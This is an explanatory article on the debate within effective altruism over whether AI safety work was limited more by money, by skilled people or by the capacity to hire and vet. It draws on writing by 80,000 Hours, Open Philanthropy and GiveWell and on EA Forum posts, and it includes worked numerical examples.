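# Was AI safety short of talent or short of money? The debate and what it shows about absorbing resources

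## What it means for a field to be short of talent or short of money

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which the UK government's AI Security Institute describes as developing AI systems that operate according to people's goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. Some researchers run experiments on existing models and others work on theory. Policy specialists advise governments, and operations staff keep the organisations running. Technical researchers work at AI companies, in universities and in independent nonprofits, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, have their own safety teams. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments also hire technical staff, and the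 AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100.

Labs and governments pay for their own teams, while many nonprofits and academics depend on grants. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Some funds have several kinds of backer. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million at the UK AI Security Institute, gets money from governments, companies and philanthropists. It makes grants of up to £1 million, and occasionally more.

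Many people who took an early interest in AI safety belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Whether the field lacked people or money affected their choice between working in AI safety and earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job elsewhere and donating much of the income. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* describes Jeff, a software engineer at Google who earned $250,000 and donated half of it, at a time when the head of a nonprofit might earn $65,000. His $125,000 could pay nearly two such salaries, but only if the nonprofits had good candidates to hire. If they had money but could not find people, Jeff might have contributed more by applying for a job himself, provided he had the skills they wanted.

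### Todd's definition

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, set out the distinction in the organization's November 2015 article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. He called a cause talent-constrained if one more paid worker with a given type of talent would produce much more progress than a donation equal to that worker's salary. A cause is funding-constrained if capable people and sound projects are available but lack of money stops them. Todd considered AI safety talent-constrained.

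*Constraints on effective altruism*, a wiki article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives the example of two organisations with ten staff each. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has less than $1 million, which only just covers its costs, and cannot afford to hire the several suitable people who have asked it for work. A is more talent-constrained and B is more funding-constrained, and most real organisations fall somewhere between them.

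Todd restated the definition for economists in terms of elasticities. The elasticity of output with respect to an input is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one per cent. In this version, a cause is talent-constrained when its output is much more elastic with respect to the talent than with respect to the funding needed to hire that talent at market rates.

The last phrase matters because it limits the funding to what pays for these workers. If L is the number of workers with the talent and w is their salary, that funding is wL. One per cent more talent is L/100 people, and one per cent more of the funding is wL/100 dollars, which is exactly what those people cost. Both versions of the definition therefore compare a worker with a worker's salary. Using the whole budget instead would be misleading. Suppose a field spends a tenth of its money on senior researchers,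 and one more of them would add as much as a donation of five times their salary. Output would still respond more to one per cent more money than to one per cent more senior researchers, because one per cent of the whole budget is ten times one per cent of spending on senior researchers.

A field can have money and still be short of talent, because money and labour are not perfect substitutes. If they were, a donation equal to a salary would always buy as much progress as the worker makes. But labour comes in many types, and some take years to train, so a donor who wants more of a scarce type may have to pay unusually high salaries or wait. Todd thought that some conversion rate between money and talent always exists, but that the rate is poor in a talent-constrained cause. Each input therefore has its own marginal value, which is the output that one more unit adds while the other inputs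 stay the same. The binding constraint is the input that would add the most if increased now, when more of the others would add little.

### A field with ten research leads

An invented example shows how a field can go from being short of money to being short of people, even if the people available stay the same. Every project needs one research lead, a senior researcher able to set a direction and supervise others, and three junior researchers. Each person costs $150,000, so a project costs $600,000. The field has ten leads and 40 juniors who are willing to work. The number of projects it can run is the smallest of the number of leads, a third of the number of juniors, and the budget divided by $600,000.

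| Budget | Projects | Idle money | Idle leads | Idle juniors | What would add a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 5 | none | 5 | 25 | $600,000 |
| $6 million | 10 | none | none | 10 | a lead and $600,000 together |
| $9 million | 10 | $3 million | none | 10 | a lead |

With $3 million, the field can increase its output only by raising more money, because an eleventh lead would join the five who already have nothing to do. Above $6 million, which is enough to fund a project for each of the ten leads, the field is short of leads instead. With $9 million, it could pay for 15 projects but has leads for only ten, so $3 million goes unspent and ten juniors find no work. That $3 million is a funding overhang, meaning money committed to a cause beyond what its people and projects can use well at present. A further donation would only add to the overhang, whereas an eleventh lead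 could start a project at once with three of the spare juniors and $600,000 of the unspent money.

Todd's test gives the same result. At $9 million, one more lead adds a project, while a donation of $150,000 adds nothing. At $3 million, a lead whose salary is already paid covers a quarter of the cost of a sixth project, exactly as much as a $150,000 donation would. The result depends on the type of worker, though. At $9 million another junior adds nothing, because the field is short of leads and has juniors to spare. Three more leads would bring the field to 13 projects and occupy 39 of the 40 juniors. A fourth could not start a project with the one junior left, so juniors would become the binding constraint, with $1.2 million still unspent.

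The sharp switch comes from the fixed recipe of one lead and three juniors. Real organisations can vary it. A lead can take on a fourth junior and supervise all four a little less well, or a funder can pay for more computing power so that the same team gets more done. Extra money therefore usually loses value gradually past the switching point. People in the same field can also differ widely on how much funding a researcher is worth. 80,000 Hours asked four biomedical professors how much yearly funding they would give up to gain one very good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two of the four gave figures in the millions, according to Todd's 2015 article for 80,000 Hours.

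Funders who see unspent money have good reason to spend it on finding and training research leads, which should bring the two marginal values closer together. But people take time to learn to lead research, and the gap remains until they have.

The ten idle juniors also show how a field can lack talent and still turn applicants away, and something similar happens in AI safety. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship (a programme of some months that trains people for AI safety work, usually under a mentor), interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality falls, even when funding exists, so organisations wait for people who need little supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, reports that many research fellowships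 accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants and that senior researchers are still scarce. Both sources fit a field with plenty of juniors and too few leads, but neither measures the size of the shortage, because the MATS findings are impressions from interviews and the acceptance rates come from the reviewer's own unpublished count.

The answer also depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose that $300,000 and two years of training turn a junior into a lead, and treat the $9 million as a single pot. The idle $3 million can't fund any extra projects this year, but over three years it can, at $900,000 each including training. Each extra project needs four spare juniors, one to promote and three to work under the new lead, so the ten available are enough for two projects. A donor looking one year ahead would call this field talent-constrained and give elsewhere, while a donor looking three years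 ahead would find that money still buys projects, at one and a half times the old price, until the juniors run out. If the existing leads have to do the training, the gain is smaller because they have less time for their own projects.

### Todd's revision of 2018

By November 2018 Todd thought that talk of talent gaps had confused people, partly through 80,000 Hours' own fault. In 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* he listed nine misconceptions. The central correction was that fields rarely lack "talent" in general. They lack people with specific skills. For AI he named four kinds of people:

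- machine-learning researchers who understand AI safety, especially those able to do field-defining work
- operations staff able to run a small nonprofit or an academic institute
- strategy and policy researchers able to bring order to questions that nobody has yet framed clearly
- policy experts who know the issue and have the standing to work in influential government posts

Posts that require a more specific profile are harder to fill, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people cannot easily help to close it. A rejected applicant lacks the particular combination of qualities that the employer wanted, but does not necessarily lack talent. Todd added that a typical application process accepts between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants, so an organisation three times as keen to hire as the average would still accept only 3 to 30 per cent.

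Some of these shortages have lasted. Eight years later, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* again lists senior operations staff among the hardest people to find, and describes general operations openings that attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Other shortages eased quickly. Todd wrote in 2018 that some posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier had drawn so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart. He warned that organisations tend to describe their needs over the next year or so, while people building skills should think about the next five to 20 years.

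Todd also rejected the idea that a shortage of money and a shortage of people are opposites. More funding does tend to make hiring the tighter limit, but an organisation can be short of both. His example is one with a simple model that it could expand with little management, but which lacks the money for the large, expensive staff it would need, whose skills are rare and hard to measure. An organisation can also be short of neither, as several reported in 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey. Its managers may have no time to supervise anyone else, coordination may already take up too much of the day, or it may need a better idea of what to do next. If the invented field had a director who could oversee only eight projects, then with $9 million and ten leads it would run eight, leaving two leads and $4.2 million idle. Another lead or donation would not let it run any more.

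Needs also differ between causes. Todd wrote that global health was significantly more short of money than work on global catastrophic risks, which include AI safety. In 2015, a post on the EA Forum argued that 50 to 80 per cent of effective altruists should earn to give in the long run. It generalised mainly from one charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, which needs only a couple of people to run it and can absorb millions of dollars. Todd replied in an 80,000 Hours article that year that the charity evaluator GiveWell had selected the foundation precisely because it lacked money. Someone who generalised from GiveWell itself, which did not need much extra money, would reach the opposite conclusion.

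The 2018 article from 80,000 Hours also gives another definition then in use, under which an organisation is talent-constrained when a person who could take an important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. Todd noticed that this definition can mislead when candidates for different jobs have different earning power. Suppose one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a lead community organiser, neither is very short of money, and both would gain equally from the hire. Good candidates for the operations job, unlike good community organisers, could earn a great deal in business and donate it. Under this definition, the second organisation is therefore more talent-constrained, although its need for staff is no greater. The 2015 definition largely avoids this problem because it compares the worker with the salary for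 the job, not with what the worker might have earned elsewhere.

Todd also argued that an organisation might give up a large sum to keep someone it has just hired and still be right not to hire anyone else, because a new hiring round brings costs, delays and risks that keeping an existing employee does not. He added that employers cannot always close a talent gap by raising salaries. He also complained that people equated "direct work" with jobs at effective altruist nonprofits, when universities, governments and companies could take on far more people.

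He changed his terms more than his career advice. He advised people who might suit one of the scarce roles to try for it first, test their fit without committing much, and keep a good backup plan. He rarely thought that earning to give should be their top priority, but he still recommended it, or building useful experience, to people whose skills did not match the shortages. He also wrote that additional donations are usually still valuable even when a field's tightest limit is a particular skill.

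## The view that AI safety had more money than good researchers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, argued before Todd did that people were scarcer than money. In a conference call about careers, he called GiveWell "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor", a remark Todd quoted in his 2015 article for 80,000 Hours. Todd dates the call to 2013, while Karnofsky's own summary, *Conference Call on Altruistic Career Choice* (2014), dates it to January 2014. Karnofsky expected GiveWell to go on raising money easily, but it was struggling to find people who understood a subject and knew how to get things done. He thought money could buy only some of that.

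The remark was about GiveWell and effective altruism as a whole, not AI safety, and Karnofsky allowed that the situation might be temporary. In an interview that October, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection* (2014), he said that his organisation's top causes, by contrast, seemed to have too few people because they had too little money, so jobs in them would be hard to get. He thought shortages of people and money tended to go together.

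### Todd's case in 2015

Todd's evidence on AI safety came mostly from funders who could not find enough to fund. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had raised large academic grants for safety research, and he doubted they could fill every post with a talented researcher. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, the amount it estimated the remaining good proposals needed. Todd also knew of other large funders, some of them billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones.

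In Todd's account, good researchers attracted money much faster than funding could produce more of them. He did not expect higher salaries to help much, because the skills took many years to gain and few people were interested in the work. Other funders doubted that the research could make progress at all. Showing them that it could was the most useful step, and earlier demonstrations of progress had brought in a lot more money.

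The best-documented evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's first grant round, which Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes. The institute had about $6 million of Musk's donation to give out and nearly 300 applicants. After reading the first applications, Open Philanthropy concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. It added $1,186,000, about a fifth more, which was enough to fund all the proposals the review panel considered strongest, and 37 projects received grants. Open Philanthropy also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than it had expected from the institute's early estimate.

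This supports Todd, though the terms of the round may have deterred some good proposals. The schedule was tight, and the institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 stood a better chance. Applicants from leading institutions withdrew some strong proposals between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were partly responsible and might also explain why the winning projects included little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the advances in AI at the time.

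Funders could in principle have hired capable computer scientists who had no particular interest in AI risk. Todd explained why he thought this would work badly in a footnote that he called especially uncertain. It would create a principal-agent problem, which arises when an employer cannot easily monitor the work of someone who does not share the employer's aims. The questions in AI safety were vague, and it was hard to judge progress from day to day. A researcher who did not care about the problem might not even be able to guess which directions the funder would find valuable. Once a donor had hired everyone whose values it trusted, it would have to give up on work that was hard to monitor or pay far more to keep people's incentives in line with its own. Charities that hand out malaria nets have less of this difficulty because a donor can check what they deliver.

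The argument is strongest for a young field in which researchers do not yet agree on what counts as a result. It weakens as a field develops standard problems and tests, because funders can then judge people's work without knowing their motives.

### Why he expected the gap to grow and to last

Todd predicted that the shortage of people would get worse over the next two to five years. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years, since many of them were just starting well-paid careers. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion but was then granting only several tens of millions a year. He calculated that it would have to give well over $400 million a year to spend the whole sum, since a 5 per cent return on $8 billion is $400 million and spreading the capital over 40 years adds $200 million. Adding the two overstates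 the amount, because returns shrink as the fund is spent, but a level payment that used up the fund in 40 years would still be about $466 million a year.

He knew of nothing that would increase the supply of people at anything like the same rate. As existing staff gained experience, they would be able to use more money, but he doubted this would amount to tenfold growth. Newcomers might arrive once they saw that money was available, but they would need time to learn the skills and win funders' trust, and organisations would need time to grow.

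His reasons for expecting the imbalance to last were more speculative. Organisations in the movement had already attracted large donors from outside it, which they found easier than hiring outsiders who did not share their way of thinking. Effective altruism also seemed to appeal especially to people in finance and technology, who could become large donors. Finally, any donor can fill a funding gap once someone has pointed it out, but building a trusted team takes time.

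The forecast about Open Philanthropy was roughly right. Its grants rose from about $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017, according to Todd's July 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, *Is effective altruism growing?* Open Philanthropy then held its grants steady for several years to review its progress and build up its staff, which fits the claim that money was not its tightest limit. The tenfold rise in earning to give is harder to check, but six years later Todd's impression was that giving through several groups of smaller donors had more than doubled.

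Todd became less sure of the trend for a time. Between 2017 and 2019 no new donor appeared on the scale of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. Todd thought the number of people might be catching up with the funding. He changed his mind again when technology shares and cryptocurrencies soared in 2020 and 2021. The boom made a billionaire of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had taken up earning to give after hearing the case for it in 2012.

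### The estimates of 2021

In the July 2021 article, Todd estimated that about $46 billion was committed to effective altruism, up from roughly $10 billion in 2015. This was money its owners intended to give, and most of it was still in shares and other assets. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion and the founders of FTX for $16.5 billion. The movement was spending about $420 million a year, around 1 per cent of the total, though the spending figure dated from early 2020, before much of the new wealth existed. Todd also estimated that there were about 7,400 active members, meaning people who would rate their own engagement at 3 or more out of 5. He described all these figures as extremely rough.

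To show what had happened to the balance, he worked through an example with what he called semi-made-up numbers. The money earns 2 per cent a year, which donors can spend for ever without reducing the capital. They employ 30 per cent of the members at an average cost of $100,000 each. The overhang is whatever income remains after paying them, so it is a yearly sum. If W is the wealth, y the yield, N the number of members, s the share employed and c the cost of each, then

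overhang = yW − scN.

For 2015, Todd assumed $10 billion and 2,500 members. That gives $200 million of income and a wage bill of $75 million for 750 employees, leaving $125 million. For 2021, he assumed $50 billion and 7,500 members. That gives $1 billion of income and a wage bill of $225 million for 2,250 employees, leaving $775 million. Money grew fivefold and membership threefold, while the surplus grew more than sixfold. The surplus would have grown even if money and membership had risen at the same rate, because income exceeded the wage bill from the start.

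The other rows of this table change Todd's assumptions for 2021.

| Case | Wealth | Income a year | Cost of staff | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's 2015 | $10bn | $200m | $75m | $125m |
| Todd's 2021 | $50bn | $1,000m | $225m | $775m |
| 4% yield | $50bn | $2,000m | $225m | $1,775m |
| 10% of members employed | $50bn | $1,000m | $75m | $925m |
| All members employed | $50bn | $1,000m | $750m | $250m |
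| $300,000 a head | $50bn | $1,000m | $675m | $325m |
| No FTX money | $33.5bn | $670m | $225m | $445m |
| No FTX money, other wealth halved | $16.8bn | $335m | $225m | $110m |

Todd thought the 2 per cent yield might be very conservative, because donors willing to use up their capital over 30 years, about the length of a career, could spend 3 or 4 per cent. The assumed employment rate of 30 per cent was also probably too high. From a 2019 survey, he estimated that about 650 of the movement's 6,500 active members that year, or 10 per cent, worked at organisations within it. Correcting either figure makes the overhang larger. A higher cost per person makes it smaller, but the cost would have to reach about $444,000 to eliminate it. That is possible for a project that needs expensive equipment, but high for a salary.

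The weakest assumption was that the wealth would last. Todd warned in 80,000 Hours that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value, and that the founders could not sell much of their stake without driving down the price. He also thought technology shares and cryptocurrencies were fairly likely to crash in the short term. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried had lost almost all of his fortune. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes Karnofsky as writing that Open Philanthropy's available capital had also fallen over the past year, although public estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth made that capital look smaller than it was. If the remaining wealth had halved, the overhang would have been smaller than in 2015, even though both money and membership had grown greatly.

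The calculation also treats members' salaries as the only use for the money. Todd acknowledged that donors could invest the surplus or hire people outside the movement, for example by funding academic research. But he thought the movement would then miss some especially good opportunities that needed people who shared its outlook. The calculation therefore depends on the principal-agent argument, because the number of members would matter much less if outsiders could do the work nearly as well.

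As a second check, he compared the money with the value of the members' future work. He guessed that a year of a member's work was worth between $50,000 and $500,000, and that the average career had 20 years left. Each member's future work would then be worth $1 million to $10 million, and that of 7,400 members $7.4 billion to $74 billion. His central estimate was about $20 billion, less than half of the $46 billion committed. But the top of the range is well above $46 billion, so people could still have been the larger resource.

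### How much of the money was for AI safety

These totals cover all of effective altruism. They include $3.3 billion for future gifts from GiveWell's donors, who mostly support global health. Todd said it was less obvious that global health had an overhang. He thought the surplus was in work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety, and in building the movement.

Todd published figures for AI alone in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). The movement spent about $416 million in 2019, including $40 million on risks from AI, and about 430 highly engaged members worked on the subject. Todd valued each person's work at $100,000 a year, which gave $43 million of labour compared with $40 million of funding, and he called AI "balanced". Biosecurity had $41 million of funding and only 96 people, or about $427,000 per person, compared with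 $93,000 in AI. Todd warned that his value for a year's work could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

These figures are consistent with the claim that AI safety had money to spare, because they record what funders spent, not what they were willing to spend. In the invented field with ten research leads, spending stays at $6 million whether the budget is $6 million or $9 million. Funders spend little when they have little money or when they cannot find good projects, so the $40 million could reflect either. Todd's own explanation was that biosecurity already had a conventional research community that could take grants, while AI safety had to create one first.

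Nobody had set aside a fixed share of the $46 billion for AI. If AI had kept its 10 per cent share of spending, it would have received $100 million of the $1 billion yearly income in Todd's example, two and a half times what it received in 2019. At the 28 per cent that attendees of a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders thought ideal, it would have received $280 million. Todd's claim about AI safety therefore rested less on his totals than on what funders told him about the shortage of people, and on surveys of how much money leaders said they would give up for a good hire.

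### Megaprojects and the FTX Future Fund

By late 2021 the worry had become how to spend the money. In a talk that October, which 80,000 Hours published as *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd said the movement was spending about $400 million a year and needed to pass $1 billion. He said many of its projects, including 80,000 Hours, would struggle to use more than $10 million a year well. He therefore called for "megaprojects", each able to spend $100 million a year cost-effectively. He did not know what they should be, but he gave three rough examples, none of them in AI safety: a worldwide programme to detect new pathogens, a school or university inspired by effective altruism, and taking over as the largest funder of nuclear security.

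Bankman-Fried's foundation, the FTX Future Fund (2022), announced in February that it would give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle give $1 billion. It wanted projects that could grow to use tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it listed the safe development of AI among its areas of interest. Its main aim for 2022 was to test ways of giving that could work at very large scale. One method it tested was an open call for applications, which drew about 1,700 in three weeks.

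That May the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had helped to found effective altruism and was on the fund's team, recalled that in 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism had paid salaries of £15,000 and worked from the basement of an estate agent's office (*EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill 2022). By 2022, donors sympathetic to the movement could spend about $2 billion a year from their returns alone, assuming 5 per cent after inflation. He expected spending on this scale to be "a truly enormous challenge" in areas such as AI risk, where few or no organisations could use such sums productively. He supposed that the Future Fund might give $300 million in 2022, which would still be $1.2 billion less than the yearly return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and his FTX colleague Gary Wang.

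MacAskill was more sympathetic than most of his colleagues to saving money for later, but he still wanted to spend much faster. One reason was that organisations able to absorb money take years to build, and a movement that has them can still decide not to use them. He accepted that this meant backing some projects that were less cost-effective but could grow much larger. He thought failure through lack of ambition might be more likely than failure through bad spending.

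The fund gave money away quickly, but only a small part went to AI. By about mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth roughly $132 million. Of these, 76 were in AI and worth about $20 million, which was half as much as the whole movement had spent on AI in 2019 but only 15 per cent of the fund's total. The average AI grant was about $260,000, far below the scale of a megaproject. The open call produced 69 grants worth $27 million across all subjects. MacAskill noted that the fund rejected more than 95 per cent of open-call applications even though it was trying to expand rapidly. Good projects may have been scarce, as proponents of this view expected, but a small team reading 1,700 applications may also have missed some.

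### Complaints about easy money

In the spring of 2022, members of the movement began to complain that the money was attracting the wrong people. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a later post about the argument, quotes one of the sharpest complaints, "The Vultures Are Circling", from April. Its pseudonymous author, CitizenTen, described people boasting online that they had got grants just by pretending to care about a cause, and chat servers devoted to gaming the application process. CitizenTen also argued that a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions attached, more than most adults earn in a year, gave young people a reason to cheat. Other popular posts that spring raised concerns about how the free spending looked and whether it would distort people's judgement. Ben Kuhn argued in May that outright grift was the bigger risk.

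Most of this evidence is anecdotal. CitizenTen reported remarks from unnamed people, and the examples concern scholarships and student groups more than AI research. MacAskill thought some of the stories had become distorted in retelling, but he took the underlying worry seriously. Someone who lives on rice and beans and gives money away is probably sincere, because pretending would be unpleasant, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether someone flies business class to save time for important work or to enjoy the comfort. He also feared that mediocre projects would survive too long, because a nonprofit that does little good does not go bankrupt the way an unprofitable company does.

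Todd argued in 2015 that funders needed people whose values they could trust, and that such people were scarce. The complaints pointed to a difficulty he had left out, which is that each applicant becomes harder to judge if larger grants also attract people who imitate those values. Extra money can then worsen the shortage of trusted people, at least until funders find better ways of telling who is sincere.

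Todd himself was unhappy with the term "funding overhang", as he had been with "talent gaps" in 2018. In the October 2021 talk he admitted that it wrongly made grants sound easy to get. The following July, *Let's stop saying funding overhang* (Todd, 2022) proposed dropping the term because it implied that there was a correct amount of money. Todd thought that more money was always useful, but with diminishing returns. He preferred to speak of a bar, meaning the cost-effectiveness of the last grant worth making, which falls when new donors arrive and rises when markets drop.

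One commenter replied that this was part of a pattern, in which 80,000 Hours popularised a simple idea and later told people that they had taken it too far. Todd partly agreed, but he doubted that anyone had chosen the wrong career because of the word "overhang". He also roughly estimated that the bar in work on the long-term future had fallen from perhaps 10 units in 2015 to 2 at the height of the boom, then risen to 3 by July 2022. By that estimate, the last dollar given at the peak did about a fifth as much good as the last one given in 2015.

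## The view that hiring, managing and vetting were the real limits

Others in effective altruism thought that the money and the able applicants were already there, but that organisations could not bring them together. An employer has to find a suitable person, check that they can do the work, then train and supervise them. A funder has to do much the same with the projects that apply to it. On this view, the main limit is the time of the few experienced people who can do this. Todd's 2018 article for 80,000 Hours had allowed for that possibility.

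### Why money does not simply buy staff

GiveWell's *We can't (simply) buy capacity* (2013) explained why the charity evaluator didn't hire more people when it had the money to, a question outsiders often asked. In GiveWell's experience, a new hire usually reduced what the organisation could do at first, because senior staff gave up their own work to make the hire succeed. Outsiders tended to assume that an employer posts a job, picks the best candidate and loses little if the choice turns out badly.

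Hiring took up senior staff's time before GiveWell even advertised a job. Much of its research was new, so they had to do a task themselves, sometimes with several false starts, before they understood it well enough to hand it over. CVs and interviews of an hour or two predicted performance very poorly. Some outstanding employees had looked borderline as candidates, and some apparent stars fitted badly. GiveWell came to rely on referrals and trial periods, which were more informative but took longer. The whole process could take six to 12 months or more, and by then the work might have changed.

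A new analyst at GiveWell saved time only once colleagues could rely on their work. GiveWell had had significant problems when it used work without checking it first, so it began to set aside time for training, detailed evaluation and regular meetings. Analysts who did well on easily checked tasks moved on to harder ones, and a few eventually learned to train others. When someone was a poor fit, managers had to work out why, look for a different role and give fair notice. Some hires took more management time than their work saved, but the good ones were worth the time many times over.

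An invented organisation with five senior staff shows how this limits growth. Each can spare 300 hours a year, or 1,500 hours in all. Finding and testing a new person takes 150 hours and the first year of training takes another 150, so the organisation can hire five people a year. If two of them don't work out, it gains three. Doubling the budget changes none of these numbers. More careful selection might help. If it raised the total to 350 hours per hire but four in five hires worked out, the organisation would hire only 4.3 people a year on average but gain 3.4. These constraints limit how fast the organisation grows rather than its final size, because each employee who learns to train others adds 300 hours a year, enough for one more recruit. Supervision after the first year, which the example leaves out, would slow growth.

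Employers can buy capacity more easily when they can say exactly what they want and recognise the skill on a CV. GiveWell had relatively little trouble paying contractors to do its bookkeeping and build parts of its website. It could not do the same with research, which required constant judgement about what to investigate, or with management, because a manager had to know the work well enough to assess it. Steady funding also helped GiveWell more than a large bank balance, because it hired people in the hope that they would stay for several years. A donation it could count on every year was worth far more to it than one that might not recur.

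GiveWell offered little evidence for these claims because it could not discuss individual employees' performance, and it suggested that readers ask people they knew at start-ups. Its argument was also about charity research, and applies to AI safety to the extent that safety work is equally hard to define and check.

### Open Philanthropy's hiring round of 2018

Open Philanthropy documented its own experience in more detail. In February 2018 it advertised for generalist research analysts, and hiring them was one of its main priorities for the year. The analysts would do work such as evaluating past grants and examining why the funder chose its causes, not alignment research. Nearly every applicant who reached the final stage did a large project on its farm animal welfare programme.

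Applicants went through a CV screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month in-person trial, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019). Open Philanthropy paid them for the tests. During the trial they received a salary, health insurance and help with housing, and those not offered a job got three months' severance. Fewer than 1 per cent of applicants explicitly withdrew.

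More than 100 applicants to Open Philanthropy had very strong CVs and seemed committed to its mission. It invited 17 people to a trial, 12 took part, and it hired four of them. It also hired one applicant without a trial because their work tests were outstanding. Muehlhauser concluded that there was a strong pool of talent, but that Open Philanthropy was weak at assessing people and putting them to work.

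Assessment was slow because good tests were hard to design. Open Philanthropy borrowed some from GiveWell, which had refined them over years. These seemed fair and reliable but were less relevant to the job. A new test that simulated evaluating a grant was more relevant but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. In most cases the staff could not tell who would suit the work until about two months into the trial, and Muehlhauser doubted that they could reduce this to less than four to six weeks.

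Putting people to work was hard because much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy too. Staff had no finished examples to show candidates and too few training materials, so candidates were unsure what the assessors wanted. Muehlhauser thought completing these materials could take years. The trial was also more stressful for candidates than staff had realised. Open Philanthropy decided to try out far fewer people a year in the near future, although it had plenty of money and had just found more good applicants than it could use.

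The evidence that the pool was strong is weaker than the evidence that assessment was slow. It rests largely on CVs, which GiveWell had found to be poor predictors, and some of the 100 might have failed at the job even with good training. Muehlhauser only suspected that several of those he turned down could excel there later. The pool's strength also depended partly on staff encouraging people to apply. Of the 58 applicants who did best on the work tests, none came from cold outreach, and he thought about a quarter might not have applied without personal encouragement. Three of the five people hired might not have applied without it either.

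### Applicants without jobs

Rejected applicants were asking what the talk of talent gaps had meant. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a pseudonymous post on the EA Forum, listed 20 applications over 12 months to organisations concerned with the long-term future or with building the movement. None led to an offer, although the applicant dropped out of three. The hours listed total 298, about seven and a half working weeks, and employers paid for some of that time in only four cases. The applicant ranked 16th among roughly 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying.

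One person's bad year is weak evidence about the whole market, and the jobs were mostly in biosecurity, operations and general research. Another applicant replied that they had spent about 70 hours on applications and interviews, not counting a paid trial, and received two job offers. One was for a communications and assistant post at CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, which seemed to have very few candidates. So the number of applicants per job varied a lot even within this small group of employers.

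Jan Kulveit's *What to do with people?* (2019) proposed a way for the movement to employ more people. Kulveit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, began with a remark by Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy that the movement had no "scalable use" for large numbers of people. Teach for America, by contrast, could train thousands of graduates for one well-defined job in schools. Beckstead did not think 2,000 people should be working on AI strategy.

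Kulveit proposed breaking large problems into parts and adding layers of coordinators to hand them out. For example, 200 local groups would be hard to manage from one office, but between five and 25 regional leaders could each look after some of them. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had a long research agenda, could keep the most important questions for its own researchers and pass smaller ones to outside affiliates or to participants in AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run research programme. Kulveit estimated that applicants for some jobs were together spending years of work competing for them, and thought they could put similar effort into planning such structures.

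Commenters doubted that the coordinators existed. One wrote that organisations die when they grow too quickly, and that the lack of a hierarchy makes one hard to build. Another thought that for every person willing to manage others, a hundred needed managing. A third pointed out that GiveWell had found volunteers unreliable. Kulveit replied that volunteers do much better with a coordinator. He expected six volunteers giving a tenth of their time each, plus a coordinator giving 40 per cent, to achieve far more than ten volunteers without one, although both groups would work the same total hours. If he was right, coordination was scarcer than labour, but that also supports the doubters, since his plan needed many more coordinators.

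### Projects that nobody had time to judge

Three days after Kulveit's post, *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019) applied similar reasoning to grants. Its writer stayed anonymous to avoid harming projects that needed funding. The writer estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could have used the movement's idle money to employ its idle people. Funders might have turned them down because they were not good enough, or because nobody had time to assess them. The writer thought both were true but emphasised the lack of time.

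The evidence was anecdotal. A grantmaker told one start-up that it relied more on references because it lacked the expertise to evaluate large projects on existential risk. A second start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which put off its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and had still not replied. The writer added that EA Funds, which distributes donations from many small donors, mostly supported established groups that needed little vetting. A commenter noted that this was true of the August 2018 grants, but that the two rounds since had included newer projects.

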